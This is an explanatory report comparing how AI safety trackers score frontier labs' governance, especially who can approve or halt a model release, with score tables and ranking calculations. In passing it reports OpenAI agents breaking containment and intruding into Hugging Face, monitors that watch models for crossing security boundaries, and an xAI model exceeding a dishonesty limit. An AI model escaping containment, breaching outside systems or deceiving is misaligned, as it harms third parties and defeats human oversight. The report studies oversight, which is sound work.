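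Since October 2025, the dispute has shifted from whether OpenAI's nonprofit would lose its authority to whether it uses the authority it has. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any dedicated staff for overseeing the company. The nonprofit's safety committee has an effective right of approval over "safety and security" matters, but OpenAI hasn't published the contract language that defines them, so outsiders can't tell which decisions the right covers. They also can't tell whether the committee knew about the company's earlier containment failures before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

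The boards also overlap almost completely, so if the nonprofit's directors dismissed the company's board, they would mostly be dismissing themselves. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who didn't also sit on the company's board, although the agreements required a second such director within a year of the restructuring.

The appointment of David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards raised the question of outside interests again. Both run companies that OpenAI profiles as customers on its website. A customer might want early access to a new model and so might not welcome a delay. Here too, the business relationship is documented, but any effect on a decision is a guess. The agreements require a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but they let the company's board decide whether a relationship compromises a director's independence.

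### METR's side-by-side quotations

METR's comparison of safety frameworks groups passages from twelve companies' frameworks under nine common elements, such as conditions for halting development and arrangements for accountability. It puts the matching duties from the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 next to them. The comparison has none of the campaigning tone of the OpenAI Files, and a footnote describes it as "descriptive, not prescriptive".

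Readers can use the quotations to compare who decides on a model with who may change the rules for those decisions. A dash means the passages METR selected don't name anyone.

| Company | Who decides on a model | Who approves or reviews changes to the framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | The same decision-makers, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation |
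| Anthropic (version 2.2) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Google DeepMind | "The appropriate governance function" | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" |
| Meta | "A leadership team" | – |
| Microsoft | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | The Chief Responsible AI Officer |
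| Amazon | Senior leadership | – |
| Cohere | The chief scientist, by delegation from the chief executive | – |
| Naver | The board or its risk management committee | – |
| G42 | – | The Executive Leadership Committee |
| Magic | – | The board, for changes to its thresholds |

Executives make the decision at six of these companies, and only Naver clearly gives it to the board. Google DeepMind's wording doesn't show whether executives or directors decide. At OpenAI, the people who apply the framework can also approve changes to it. Anthropic separates these two powers, which should make it harder for executives to loosen a rule just before a launch, but it still dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

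METR gives no grades, but it counts how many frameworks contain each element, so very different promises can count the same. It lists eight frameworks as having conditions for halting development. It includes Microsoft's because the company says it "will pause development and deployment" if it can't sufficiently mitigate a risk. It also includes NVIDIA's because that framework refers to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", without specifying when that would be. All twelve frameworks count as having accountability measures, so the total doesn't show which company has a stronger check on its executives.

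METR's choice and placement of quotations also affect what readers find. METR places the passage giving OpenAI's chief executive the final decision under halting deployment, not under accountability, where many readers would look first. Its selection is still much easier to check than that of the OpenAI Files, because it draws on one short document per company and usually gives page numbers. It shows that Cohere's chief scientist has the final say on a product, but not whether the chief scientist has ever refused to approve one.

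### The Seoul promises and what followed

The Midas Project has also graded companies. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker, published in February 2025, assessed the sixteen companies that had signed the safety commitments at the 2024 summit and had until 10 February to publish their policies. The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise, among them Meta, xAI and Mistral. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.

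The tracker is less useful on decision authority, largely because a company could keep the promise it tests and still let its chief executive decide alone. According to the law firm Freshfields, signatories agreed to develop and keep reviewing internal frameworks for accountability and governance, and to give them enough resources. In its announcement of the results, the Midas Project criticised vague risk thresholds but did not discuss who approves a release.

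The group now also runs Watchtower, a dashboard that logs changes to several companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them, and compares the companies' promises with specific launches. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI had rated the model High in cybersecurity. Critics said this rating required safeguards against the model acting on goals of its own. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Two outside commentators found no ambiguity, but no independent body could settle the question before the launch, so OpenAI was interpreting the rule that limited its own decision.

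Trackers' records of xAI differ depending on what each tracker reads. METR quotes a rule from xAI's framework of August 2025, under which a model may be deployed only if it is dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week after publishing the rule, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company said the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Yet Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), an evidence sheet dated three months later, lists xAI's framework as "substantially implemented", based on the company's own survey answers. Of the three trackers, only Watchtower compared the rule with a launch, and none identifies the person at xAI who decided that the model was exempt.

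## Who can stop a launch, according to the trackers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each name an executive who approves model releases, but Google DeepMind and xAI don't. Only OpenAI's framework gives the board a general power to reverse the decision, though Anthropic needs its board's consent in one situation.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) summarised the five frameworks as they stood on 3 June 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had issued new versions in April 2026, while xAI's framework dated from August 2025 and OpenAI's from April 2025. Anthropic has since revised its policy again, most recently on 8 July, and OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite its own.

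SaferAI's item-by-item scores, which the Future of Life Institute lists on its website, date from July 2025. SaferAI updated its ratings a year later, so the 2025 scores are a better guide to what SaferAI values than to the frameworks now in force. The table shows the items most directly related to the power to stop a model.

| SaferAI item, July 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
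|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named owners for each risk | 25% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 75% |
| Risk committee at management level | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Rules for go/no-go decisions | 75% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 10% |
| Procedures for escalating incidents | 75% | 50% | 0% | 10% | 75% |
| **Decision-making (average of the four items above)** | **44%** | **28%** | **13%** | **30%** | **40%** |
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
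| Committee that advises management | 10% | 90% | 90% | 25% | 0% |
| People who can challenge management | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Board committee that oversees risk decisions | 25% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Oversight body outside the board | 75% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

### OpenAI: advisers, a chief executive and a board

Before a release, OpenAI's staff test the model and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, uses the report to determine whether the model has reached a danger threshold, or asks for deeper tests. It also reviews a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each and the remaining risk. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or different release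 conditions. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk.

The SAG approves the threat models, which are accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm, and settles doubts about whether the framework covers a particular model. But it can't hold up a launch. OpenAI states that its leadership may decide without the group's participation, and that the group cannot "filibuster". The chief executive or the designated person appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions on the group's behalf.

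Above the executives, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. FLI's evidence sheet attributes this last power to the committee, but the framework gives it to the board. OpenAI wrote this passage, which refers only to "the Board", before its October 2025 restructuring left it with one board for the nonprofit foundation and another for the company. The two boards have almost the same members, so the ambiguity probably makes little practical difference for now.

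Other documents suggest that the committee is stronger than the framework implies. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The restructuring also gave the committee a right of approval that the Preparedness Framework doesn't mention. Testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, suggests that executives have accepted its requests for delay.

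A power to reverse decisions is also weaker than a power to approve them, because the people who hold it must learn of a decision in time. If the board acts after a release, OpenAI can withdraw the model from its service but can't undo what users have already done with it.

European law has added another group of overseers at OpenAI. Under the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the directors of its Irish subsidiary oversee severe risks for EU purposes. The document doesn't mention a veto for them, and it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI makes release decisions.

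### Should safety advice be binding?

SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% for its advisory committee and 90% for board oversight. FLI's panel considered much the same arrangement and concluded that OpenAI should stop letting its leaders override the Safety Advisory Group. The two agree on the basic facts but differ on whether safety advice should bind leaders.

The case for non-binding advice comes from the separation of roles that SaferAI borrowed from older industries. Advisers with a veto would share responsibility for the decision and might be less willing to criticise it afterwards. The EU's Code of Practice follows a similar pattern. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies must assign responsibility for owning risks, supporting and monitoring how those risks are managed, overseeing that management, and checking that the process works. The summary doesn't mention a veto for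 advisers.

The argument for making the advice of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) binding is that chief executives are under pressure from investors and customers who want the next model. A warning they can reject may do little to slow them down. SaferAI's solution is the board committee, but the committee's members are outsiders with other jobs who depend on management for much of their information. The SAG sees the evidence first and meets before the release, when a refusal would be most useful.

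FLI's recommendation would achieve little by itself, because making the SAG's advice binding would move the final decision from the chief executive to a chair the chief executive appoints. A veto would be a much stronger check if the board chose the SAG's members and only the board could remove them.

OpenAI could also keep the advice non-binding but require leaders who reject it to tell the board committee before the release. The committee can already ask for this information, but the framework doesn't specifically require leaders to volunteer it. This rule would leave one person responsible for the decision and give the board a chance to act in time.

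Neither reform could change SaferAI's rating of OpenAI much. The advisory criterion covers whether a committee advises management, and OpenAI is already within ten points of full marks on it. Those ten points are worth less than a tenth of a percentage point of the overall rating. FLI's reviewers, however, could give a binding vote as much credit as they liked.

A record of how often OpenAI's leaders have rejected the SAG's advice would be better evidence than either view of how advice should work. If they never have, the group may have a veto in practice, or it may recommend only what it expects them to accept. The framework lends some support to the second explanation, because it tells the group to strive for recommendations that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

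### What OpenAI's rules required for Astra

One rule in the Preparedness Framework appears to leave leaders much less choice. If a model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The framework describes safeguards only for the High threshold, which is lower. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical.

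OpenAI's update to its framework was late. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, eleven days after its first warning about Astra, and that most of the framework dated from 2023.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, describes much stricter requirements for isolating and monitoring Astra. Training and evaluations that met them went ahead, while a significant number of other workloads stayed on hold. These requirements may count as the missing Critical standard, and if so, OpenAI followed its rule. On a stricter reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had settled the whole standard.

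OpenAI could also answer that the rule did not yet apply, because it formally designated Astra as Critical only on 1 September, in the same announcement where it judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Whoever decides when a model counts as Critical therefore also controls when the halt begins. On paper, the SAG makes that decision.

The August announcement is more specific about much smaller decisions. OpenAI's automated monitors watch its models during training and testing, and page the safety, security and research teams if a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to continue. Leadership, however, may go ahead with a launch even if the SAG hasn't finished its review.

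SaferAI gives OpenAI no credit for this arrangement because it appears only in an announcement, but it is among the clearest evidence of who at OpenAI can stop a model from doing something.

The SAG also depends on the staff who supply its evidence, and their status is disputed. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

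When OpenAI announced the coming rewrite, it discussed safeguards during training and deployment but not who makes the decisions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) shows that the company was still using the Preparedness Framework to classify Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, has sections on containing, testing and monitoring models and on responding to incidents, but none on who approves a release.

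### Anthropic: two executives, with one exception

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves development and release decisions based on risk assessments. The chief executive has the final say on whether the assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plans can go ahead. They then promptly send their decision, the underlying risk report and internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust also gets regular briefings on training, test results and safeguards. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear whether the board or the trust can veto a decision.

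As an exception, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the risk report if a decision to release a model relies heavily on the argument that it adds little danger to what competitors have already created. For example, a new Anthropic model might give real help to people planning cyberattacks when a rival already sells one that is just as helpful. The added risk might then be small even if the absolute risk is unacceptable.

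The exception covers an argument that is easy to abuse, since almost every developer can point to a less careful competitor. But somebody has to judge whether the comparison played a "major role". The RSO's duties include interpreting the policy, so the RSO apparently has a say in whether their own decision needs approval. The executives could avoid the extra approval by arguing that the absolute risk is acceptable, even if they were also thinking about the competition.

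SaferAI's 75% score for an oversight body outside the board predates this rule. It refers to the trust under version 2.2 of the policy, when the board consulted the trust about policy changes. The score covered oversight in a broad sense and did not mean that the trust could block a launch, so it is compatible with FLI's doubts about a veto. If anything, the trust's formal power over releases has grown since, though only where a comparison with competitors matters.

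Anthropic's RSO earned another 75%, for the role of executive risk officer. In SaferAI's later study of twelve companies, Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic documented such a position. FLI's reviewers also praised the role. But an officer who approves launches also takes the risks that SaferAI expects a risk officer to challenge. Anthropic partly compensates by letting staff report violations to at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. An outside reviewer also checks roughly once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but doesn't judge whether its decisions were right.

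FLI's panel treated Anthropic and OpenAI differently on executive power. It wanted to remove OpenAI leaders' ability to override the SAG. Its main recommendations for Anthropic concerned the dropped commitment to pause, vague thresholds, reliance on detecting problems rather than preventing them, and military use, and none would limit the chief executive's final say. Yet Anthropic's chief executive has no equivalent group to override, and SaferAI gave the company only 10% for a committee that advises management.

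Critics can object to a specific clause when a company creates an advisory group and reserves the right to ignore it, but a company with no such group avoids that criticism even though its executives face one fewer formal challenge. On this point, OpenAI's framework is better than the panel's recommendation suggests. Anthropic's framework has the stronger safeguard when a company justifies a release by pointing to its rivals. OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must then publicly acknowledge the change and keep its protections stricter than the competitor's, but the rule doesn't require board approval.

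### Google DeepMind: a condition without a named judge

Under its framework, Google DeepMind releases a model to the public only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. If the model has reached one of the company's capability thresholds, this includes reviewing a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough. The framework doesn't identify the governance function or its members.

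FLI tried to fill the gap from an older document. Version 2.0 of the framework gave examples of the bodies that would review and approve the company's response when a model reached a threshold: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The list joined them with "and/or", so even then a reader couldn't tell whether one council's approval was enough, or which would prevail if they disagreed. Because the councils were split between Google DeepMind and its parent, it was also unclear whether either could release a model against the other's wishes.

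SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 90% for having a committee that advises management, the same as OpenAI, and 0% for naming the owners of its risks. The company scored 13% for decision-making as a whole, the lowest of the five companies. By these scores, it has bodies that discuss risk but provides very little information about who decides.

Although both companies scored 90%, their review bodies may differ greatly in power. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes recommendations, which the company's leaders may reject. Google DeepMind's older framework had councils that would "approve" plans. If no plan could proceed without that approval, the councils had binding power, not just an advisory role. But if executives could overrule them or choose a friendlier council, they may have had less influence than the SAG.

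FLI's panel could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of the company's executives. It recommended that the company establish clear decision-making authority, appoint an executive risk officer and submit to independent audits. Google DeepMind could fix part of the problem by publishing a sentence that names the body and its powers. Until it does, outsiders know that some review must happen before a release, but not whether the reviewers can block it.

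### Meta: one officer tests, supervises and approves

Meta's previous framework left the decision to "a leadership team". In the April 2026 version, research and product teams review the assessment of the remaining risk, with help from reviewers in other fields where necessary. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can then ask for more tests, require stronger safeguards or approve the model.

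According to FLI's summary, releases also need the Chief AI Officer's approval, which leaves some doubt about whether the director can approve one alone. The officer supervises the director, so the officer almost certainly makes the final decision.

The Chief AI Officer also oversees model testing and risk reduction, and is responsible for giving the director enough staff, money and computing power. Meta has therefore given one person several roles that SaferAI's method would separate. The director may question a launch, but reports to the person who wants to approve it. Employees can anonymously report suspected violations to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the director. Two of these three take part in release decisions.

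Meta's board oversees the company's compliance with product rules and regulations. The framework doesn't specify what power the board has over developing or releasing a model, and FLI's reviewers criticised the omission. The board may still have such a power, because directors can normally overrule a company's officers even if a safety policy doesn't mention it. But Meta's written framework has no routine step at which the directors see the evidence before a launch. Mark Zuckerberg's firm control of the company also limits how independently they could act.

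SaferAI scored Meta's earlier framework. Meta got 75% for explaining its go/no-go decisions, the same as Anthropic, but 0% for both kinds of oversight. The new framework names the people in charge, which would justify a higher score than the 10% Meta received for risk owners. There is much less reason to raise the oversight scores, since the new framework adds no board committee or outside body with a stated say over releases.

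### xAI: owners for risks, but nobody for the decision

xAI's framework sets limits on test results and allows the company to restrict a model's most dangerous functions to trusted users. It also lets the company temporarily shut down a system or notify the authorities. But it doesn't name anyone who decides whether to release a model. It adds that the expected benefits of a release may outweigh the risks that a particular test reveals, so a bad result need not stop anything.

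The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no defined decision-maker at xAI and no body to advise, audit or oversee one. They concluded that xAI's limits were "effectively non-binding". The release of Grok Code Fast 1 supports that conclusion, because the model exceeded the limit on dishonesty in xAI's framework.

Yet SaferAI gave xAI 40% for decision-making in July 2025, well above OpenAI's 28%. The four items explain why:

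- xAI: (75 + 0 + 10 + 75) / 4 = 40
- OpenAI: (10 + 0 + 50 + 50) / 4 = 27.5

xAI had promised to name an owner for each major risk and to follow set procedures after an incident. OpenAI lost most of its marks because it assigned risks to nobody in particular. On the rules for go/no-go decisions, the item closest to the power to stop a launch, OpenAI led by 50% to 10%.

Naming a specific employee as the owner of a risk, such as a model helping someone build a weapon, is useful because that person is harder to ignore and can't later claim that it was somebody else's job. But responsibility for reducing a risk doesn't include the right to refuse a release, and an owner without that right could take the blame for someone else's decision. Incident procedures mostly matter after something has gone wrong.

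xAI's lead was also fragile. If its score for risk owners were 25%, the lower of the two figures in the later study by Stelling and colleagues, its decision-making average would fall to 27.5%, exactly level with OpenAI's.

A different selection of SaferAI's items puts the two companies much further apart. Suppose a reader counts only go/no-go rules, people who can challenge management, a board committee and an oversight body outside the board, all weighted equally. OpenAI then averages 54%, Anthropic 50%, Google DeepMind and Meta 25% each, and xAI 2.5%. This selection is as debatable as SaferAI's, but it is closer to the question of who could stop a launch, which xAI's framework barely addresses.

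### The trackers' codes side by side

METR counts all five companies as having conditions for halting deployment, and all except xAI as having conditions for halting development. xAI's deployment entry shows how little such a classification can reveal about who has authority, because a framework can contain conditions for stopping a release even if nobody has the job of applying them.

AI Lab Watch's 2025 version and the OpenAI Files have no scores for who approves a release.

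Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve frameworks they studied don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto. In the table below, "not specified" means the framework doesn't assign the power, though someone in the company may still have it. SaferAI's three scores are for decision-making, for advice and challenge, and for oversight. FLI grades Safety Frameworks as a whole, so its grades also reflect how well a company identifies, measures and reduces risks.

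| Developer | Who approves a release | Who advises | Who can block or reverse it | SaferAI, July 2025 | FLI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, who has the final say | No advisory committee identified | The board and the trust must approve if a comparison with competitors plays a major role; otherwise unclear | 44%, 35%, 50% | B-; veto unclear |
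| OpenAI | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | The Safety Advisory Group, whose advice leaders may reject | The board | 28%, 53%, 45% | C+; leaders should lose the power to override advice |
| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "governance function" | Councils named in an older version | Not specified | 13%, 28%, 25% | C; no body clearly able to halt a release independently |
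| Meta | The Chief AI Officer | The Director of Alignment and Risk, and reviewers from several fields | Not specified; the board oversees compliance | 30%, 21%, 0% | C-; no stated board power over releases |
| xAI | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | 40%, 4%, 0% | D; no defined decision-maker |

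## Why the trackers rank the same developers differently

All three scorecards put Anthropic first, but they rank the companies behind it differently. AI Lab Watch had Google DeepMind second and OpenAI third, while FLI and SaferAI put OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind. SaferAI also places Meta just above Google DeepMind, although Meta had a quarter of Google DeepMind's score on AI Lab Watch.

Two raters can disagree without either making a mistake. They may count different things, judge the same thing differently, or weight the same judgments differently. Researchers in finance, where companies have had conflicting ratings for much longer, have worked out how to separate these causes.

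### Six ratings of the same 924 companies

Many investors choose companies using ESG ratings, which grade environmental, social and governance performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings six agencies gave the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Credit ratings, which all estimate how likely a borrower is to default, correlate at 0.99.

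Governance had the lowest average correlation of the three areas, at 0.30. The agencies disagreed even about facts that anyone can look up. Their scores on whether a company separates the jobs of chairperson and chief executive correlated at only 0.59.

Berg and colleagues divide the disagreement into three parts:

- **Scope:** one agency counts lobbying and another ignores it.
- **Measurement:** both count labour practices, but one looks at staff turnover and the other at court cases.
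- **Weight:** both have the same scores for labour practices and lobbying, but one lets lobbying count for more.

To measure each part, they sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how much weight each agency gave each category. They then compared the agencies in pairs. They measured the effect of scope using categories that only one of the two agencies used, and the effect of measurement using shared categories, scored with a common set of weights. Weight accounted for the rest. On average, measurement contributed 56% of the disagreement, scope 38% and weight 6%.

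These percentages depend partly on how the team calculated them. When it used a different calculation, scope mattered as much as measurement, though weight was still minor. The categories also involve judgment. If the team had matched only identical indicators, it would have found no overlap between the agencies and attributed all the disagreement to scope.

This calculation isn't possible for the AI scorecards, because estimating the weights takes many more companies than categories, and FLI graded nine companies on 37 indicators. But with so few companies, a reader can trace individual disagreements by hand.

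### Scope: Meta and Google DeepMind change places

Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, and note that AI Lab Watch gave them 5% and 20%. They attribute the difference to their focus on frameworks, since other trackers also consider safety research and model cards. Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modelling how harm could occur and more detailed ones on monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". In their view, the ratings don't contradict each other because they measure different things.

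Readers can check this explanation against the category scores from AI Lab Watch (2025). The last column shows the difference between the companies' scores multiplied by the category's weight.

| Category | Google DeepMind | Meta | Weight | Points added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 29% | 1% | 27% | 7.56 |
| Boosting safety research | 56% | 28% | 14% | 3.92 |
| Planning | 26% | 0% | 6% | 1.56 |
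| Scheming risk prevention | 8% | 2% | 21% | 1.26 |
| Risk information sharing | 13% | 0% | 8% | 1.04 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 5% | 0% | 12% | 0.60 |
| Misuse prevention | 4% | 0% | 12% | 0.48 |
| **Total** | **21%** | **5%** | **100%** | **16.42** |

These are the July 2025 scores. Stein-Perlman later lowered Google DeepMind's research score to 52%, which probably explains why SaferAI's study quotes a total of 20%.

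Testing models and supporting safety research account for 70% of the gap. Most of Google DeepMind's advantage therefore comes from areas SaferAI doesn't count, which supports SaferAI's explanation.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) index supports this too, because it counts frameworks as well as tests and research. In the July 2025 edition, FLI's panel gave Google DeepMind 1.76 overall and Meta 1.06, but gave both companies 1.5 for Safety Frameworks. Nearly half of the overall difference came from Information Sharing, where Google DeepMind scored 3.0 and Meta 1.0.

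Scope explains why Google DeepMind's large lead disappears in SaferAI's study. Meta's one-point lead has a narrower cause.

| SaferAI's group of criteria | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23% | 22% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 21% |
| Risk treatment | 20% | 27% |
| Risk governance | 15% | 11% |

Meta's and Google DeepMind's scores on the first three groups each add up to 70, because Google DeepMind's better safeguards offset Meta's better risk analysis. Meta's overall lead therefore comes entirely from governance. In July 2025, SaferAI had given Google DeepMind 16% for governance, which would have put it a quarter of a point ahead of Meta.

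The two trackers' rankings therefore have very different value as evidence about decision authority. AI Lab Watch no longer scored governance, so Google DeepMind's large lead there is no evidence of whether anyone at the company can stop a release. The small gap between the two companies' governance scores from SaferAI is relevant to that question, but both scores are so low that it hardly matters which company is ahead.

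### Measurement: promises, conduct and research

SaferAI's decision to read only frameworks also affects how it scores subjects that other trackers cover. For example, both SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) consider whether employees can safely raise concerns. In the July 2025 scores listed by FLI, SaferAI gave Anthropic 90% for its speak-up culture, xAI 75%, OpenAI 1%, and Google DeepMind and Meta 0%. FLI's staff rated whistleblowing policies a year later and gave OpenAI 5.4 out of 10 and xAI 1.0, so xAI ranked second of the five companies on SaferAI's measure but last on FLI's.

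SaferAI gave OpenAI no credit for its whistleblowing policy because the policy was in a separate document from its framework. xAI put its promise in its framework, where SaferAI would find it, but told FLI little about the system behind it. The year between the two sets of scores doesn't explain the difference, because FLI was already praising OpenAI in July 2025 as the only company to have published its full policy.

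Neither measure is clearly better. A promise in a safety framework at least connects speaking up with the decisions the framework governs, while a detailed policy specifies whom employees can contact and how the company will protect them. A third measure, how the company has treated people who spoke up, would produce another ranking, in which OpenAI would lose marks for its old exit agreements.

Meta's scores show how far promises, conduct and research can diverge within one company:

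| What the tracker judged | Source | Meta's score |
|---|---|---|
| Promises to model how harm could happen | SaferAI's study | 41% |
| Assessment of its models' dangers | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | 1% |
| Safety research and help for outside researchers | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | 28% |

Meta's 41% is the highest score for risk modelling among SaferAI's twelve companies. Meta earned it with concrete scenarios, such as a model breaking into a well-protected corporate network without human help, and a list of the capabilities each would require. But when Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model, it published no numerical results from its tests of whether the model had dangerous capabilities. FLI's evidence sheet records "minimal details" on both weapons and cyberattacks, and the panel gave Meta a D for Risk Assessment.

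According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework set specific limits on dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's limits for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, left those limits out. A tracker that scores promises would mark xAI down for dropping the limits, but only one that also scores conduct could count the release of Grok 4 against the company.

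Raters can also disagree about the same passage, as SaferAI and FLI's panel do about OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, and more documents wouldn't settle that kind of dispute.

Berg and colleagues found another influence on measurement, which they call the rater effect. An agency that gave a company a good score in one category tended to give it good scores in others, and this accounted for about 15% of the variation in category scores. They suggest this may happen because analysts specialise in companies and form a general impression of each. Another possible cause is that some agencies won't give a good score on a question a company left unanswered.

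FLI's index is open to the same effect, because a reviewer's overall impression of Anthropic could influence every grade the reviewer gives it. Anthropic led five of the six domains in July 2026. It may have deserved to, but readers can't tell from the published grades whether its reputation helped. SaferAI's ratings are probably less susceptible, because their criteria are much narrower.

### Weight: 54% on the board committee changes the order

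SaferAI's July 2025 oversight score averages two equally weighted parts, and changing the weights can reverse the ranking. For a board committee that oversees risk decisions, Anthropic got 25% and OpenAI got 90%. For an oversight body outside the board, Anthropic got 75%, because of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and OpenAI got 0%. Anthropic therefore came out ahead, 50% to 45%, but OpenAI would have led if the board committee had counted for 55% of the score.

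Let *w* be the weight on the board committee, so that the other body has a weight of 1 − *w*:

- Anthropic: 25*w* + 75(1 − *w*) = 75 − 50*w*
- OpenAI: 90*w* + 0(1 − *w*) = 90*w*

The companies tie when the committee's weight, *w*, is about 0.54 (75 = 140*w*). At a weight of 0.6, OpenAI scores higher, 54% to 45%.

A board committee deserves more weight if the main concern is who can overrule the chief executive, since directors normally have that power, but a body outside the board deserves more if the concern is that directors may side with management. SaferAI weights the two equally, which is also a judgment, and here it determines which company ranks first.

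Oversight makes up 5% of SaferAI's overall rating, so moving the committee's weight to 60% would narrow the overall gap between the companies by only 0.7 points. But Anthropic's lead in the later study is only one point, 34% to 33%. OpenAI is ahead on risk identification and risk analysis, while Anthropic is ahead on risk treatment and, by 14 points, on governance. If governance counted for less than about 19% of the total instead of 25%, with the rest divided equally, OpenAI would come first. The study also gives two governance scores for OpenAI, 35% in the results tables and 39% in the appendix. If the appendix is right, the two companies tie.

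Weights mattered much less in the ESG ratings, where they contributed an average of 6% of the disagreement across hundreds of very different companies. But weights can still decide the order of two companies with similar totals and different strengths, such as Anthropic and OpenAI in SaferAI's ratings.

FLI and SaferAI weight employees' ability to speak up very differently. It makes up 3.3% of SaferAI's governance score, which is a third of the 10% given to culture. In FLI's governance domain, whistleblowing would make up 75% of the domain score if reviewers weighted the indicators equally.

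In July 2025, FLI attributed the differences between its framework grades and SaferAI's to its reviewers' weights. One reviewer had emphasised risk treatment and governance because, if nobody has "point and power", understanding the risks well is "kind of moot". Applying a simple version of that view to SaferAI's later scores, with half the weight on each of those two groups and none on the others, gives this result:

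| Company | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| OpenAI | 38% | 35% | 36.5% |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 11% | 19% |
| Meta | 20% | 15% | 17.5% |
| xAI | 5% | 16% | 10.5% |

Google DeepMind moves back above Meta, and the order matches FLI's July 2026 framework grades. This makes FLI's explanation plausible, but FLI hasn't published the weights that would confirm it.

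Weights can't explain Meta's position on AI Lab Watch, however. Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta in all seven categories, so it would rank above Meta with any set of weights.

### How closely FLI and SaferAI agree on governance

FLI and SaferAI both publish a governance result for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A rank correlation measures how similar the two rankings of these companies are. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows each company's rank in brackets. Companies with the same grade each get the average of the ranks they cover.

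| Company | FLI, July 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 | FLI, December 2025 | SaferAI, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A- (1) | 48% (1) | B- (1) | 49% (1) |
| OpenAI | C- (2.5) | 38% (2) | C+ (2) | 35% (2) |
| xAI | C- (2.5) | 23% (3) | D (4.5) | 16% (3) |
| Google DeepMind | D (4) | 16% (4) | C- (3) | 11% (5) |
| Meta | D- (5) | 15% (5) | D (4.5) | 15% (4) |

The standard formula for rank correlation squares the difference between each company's two ranks and adds up the squares. For five companies, the correlation is 1 minus one-twentieth of that sum.

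- **July 2025:** OpenAI and xAI each differ by half a rank, so the sum is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 0.5)/120 = 0.975.
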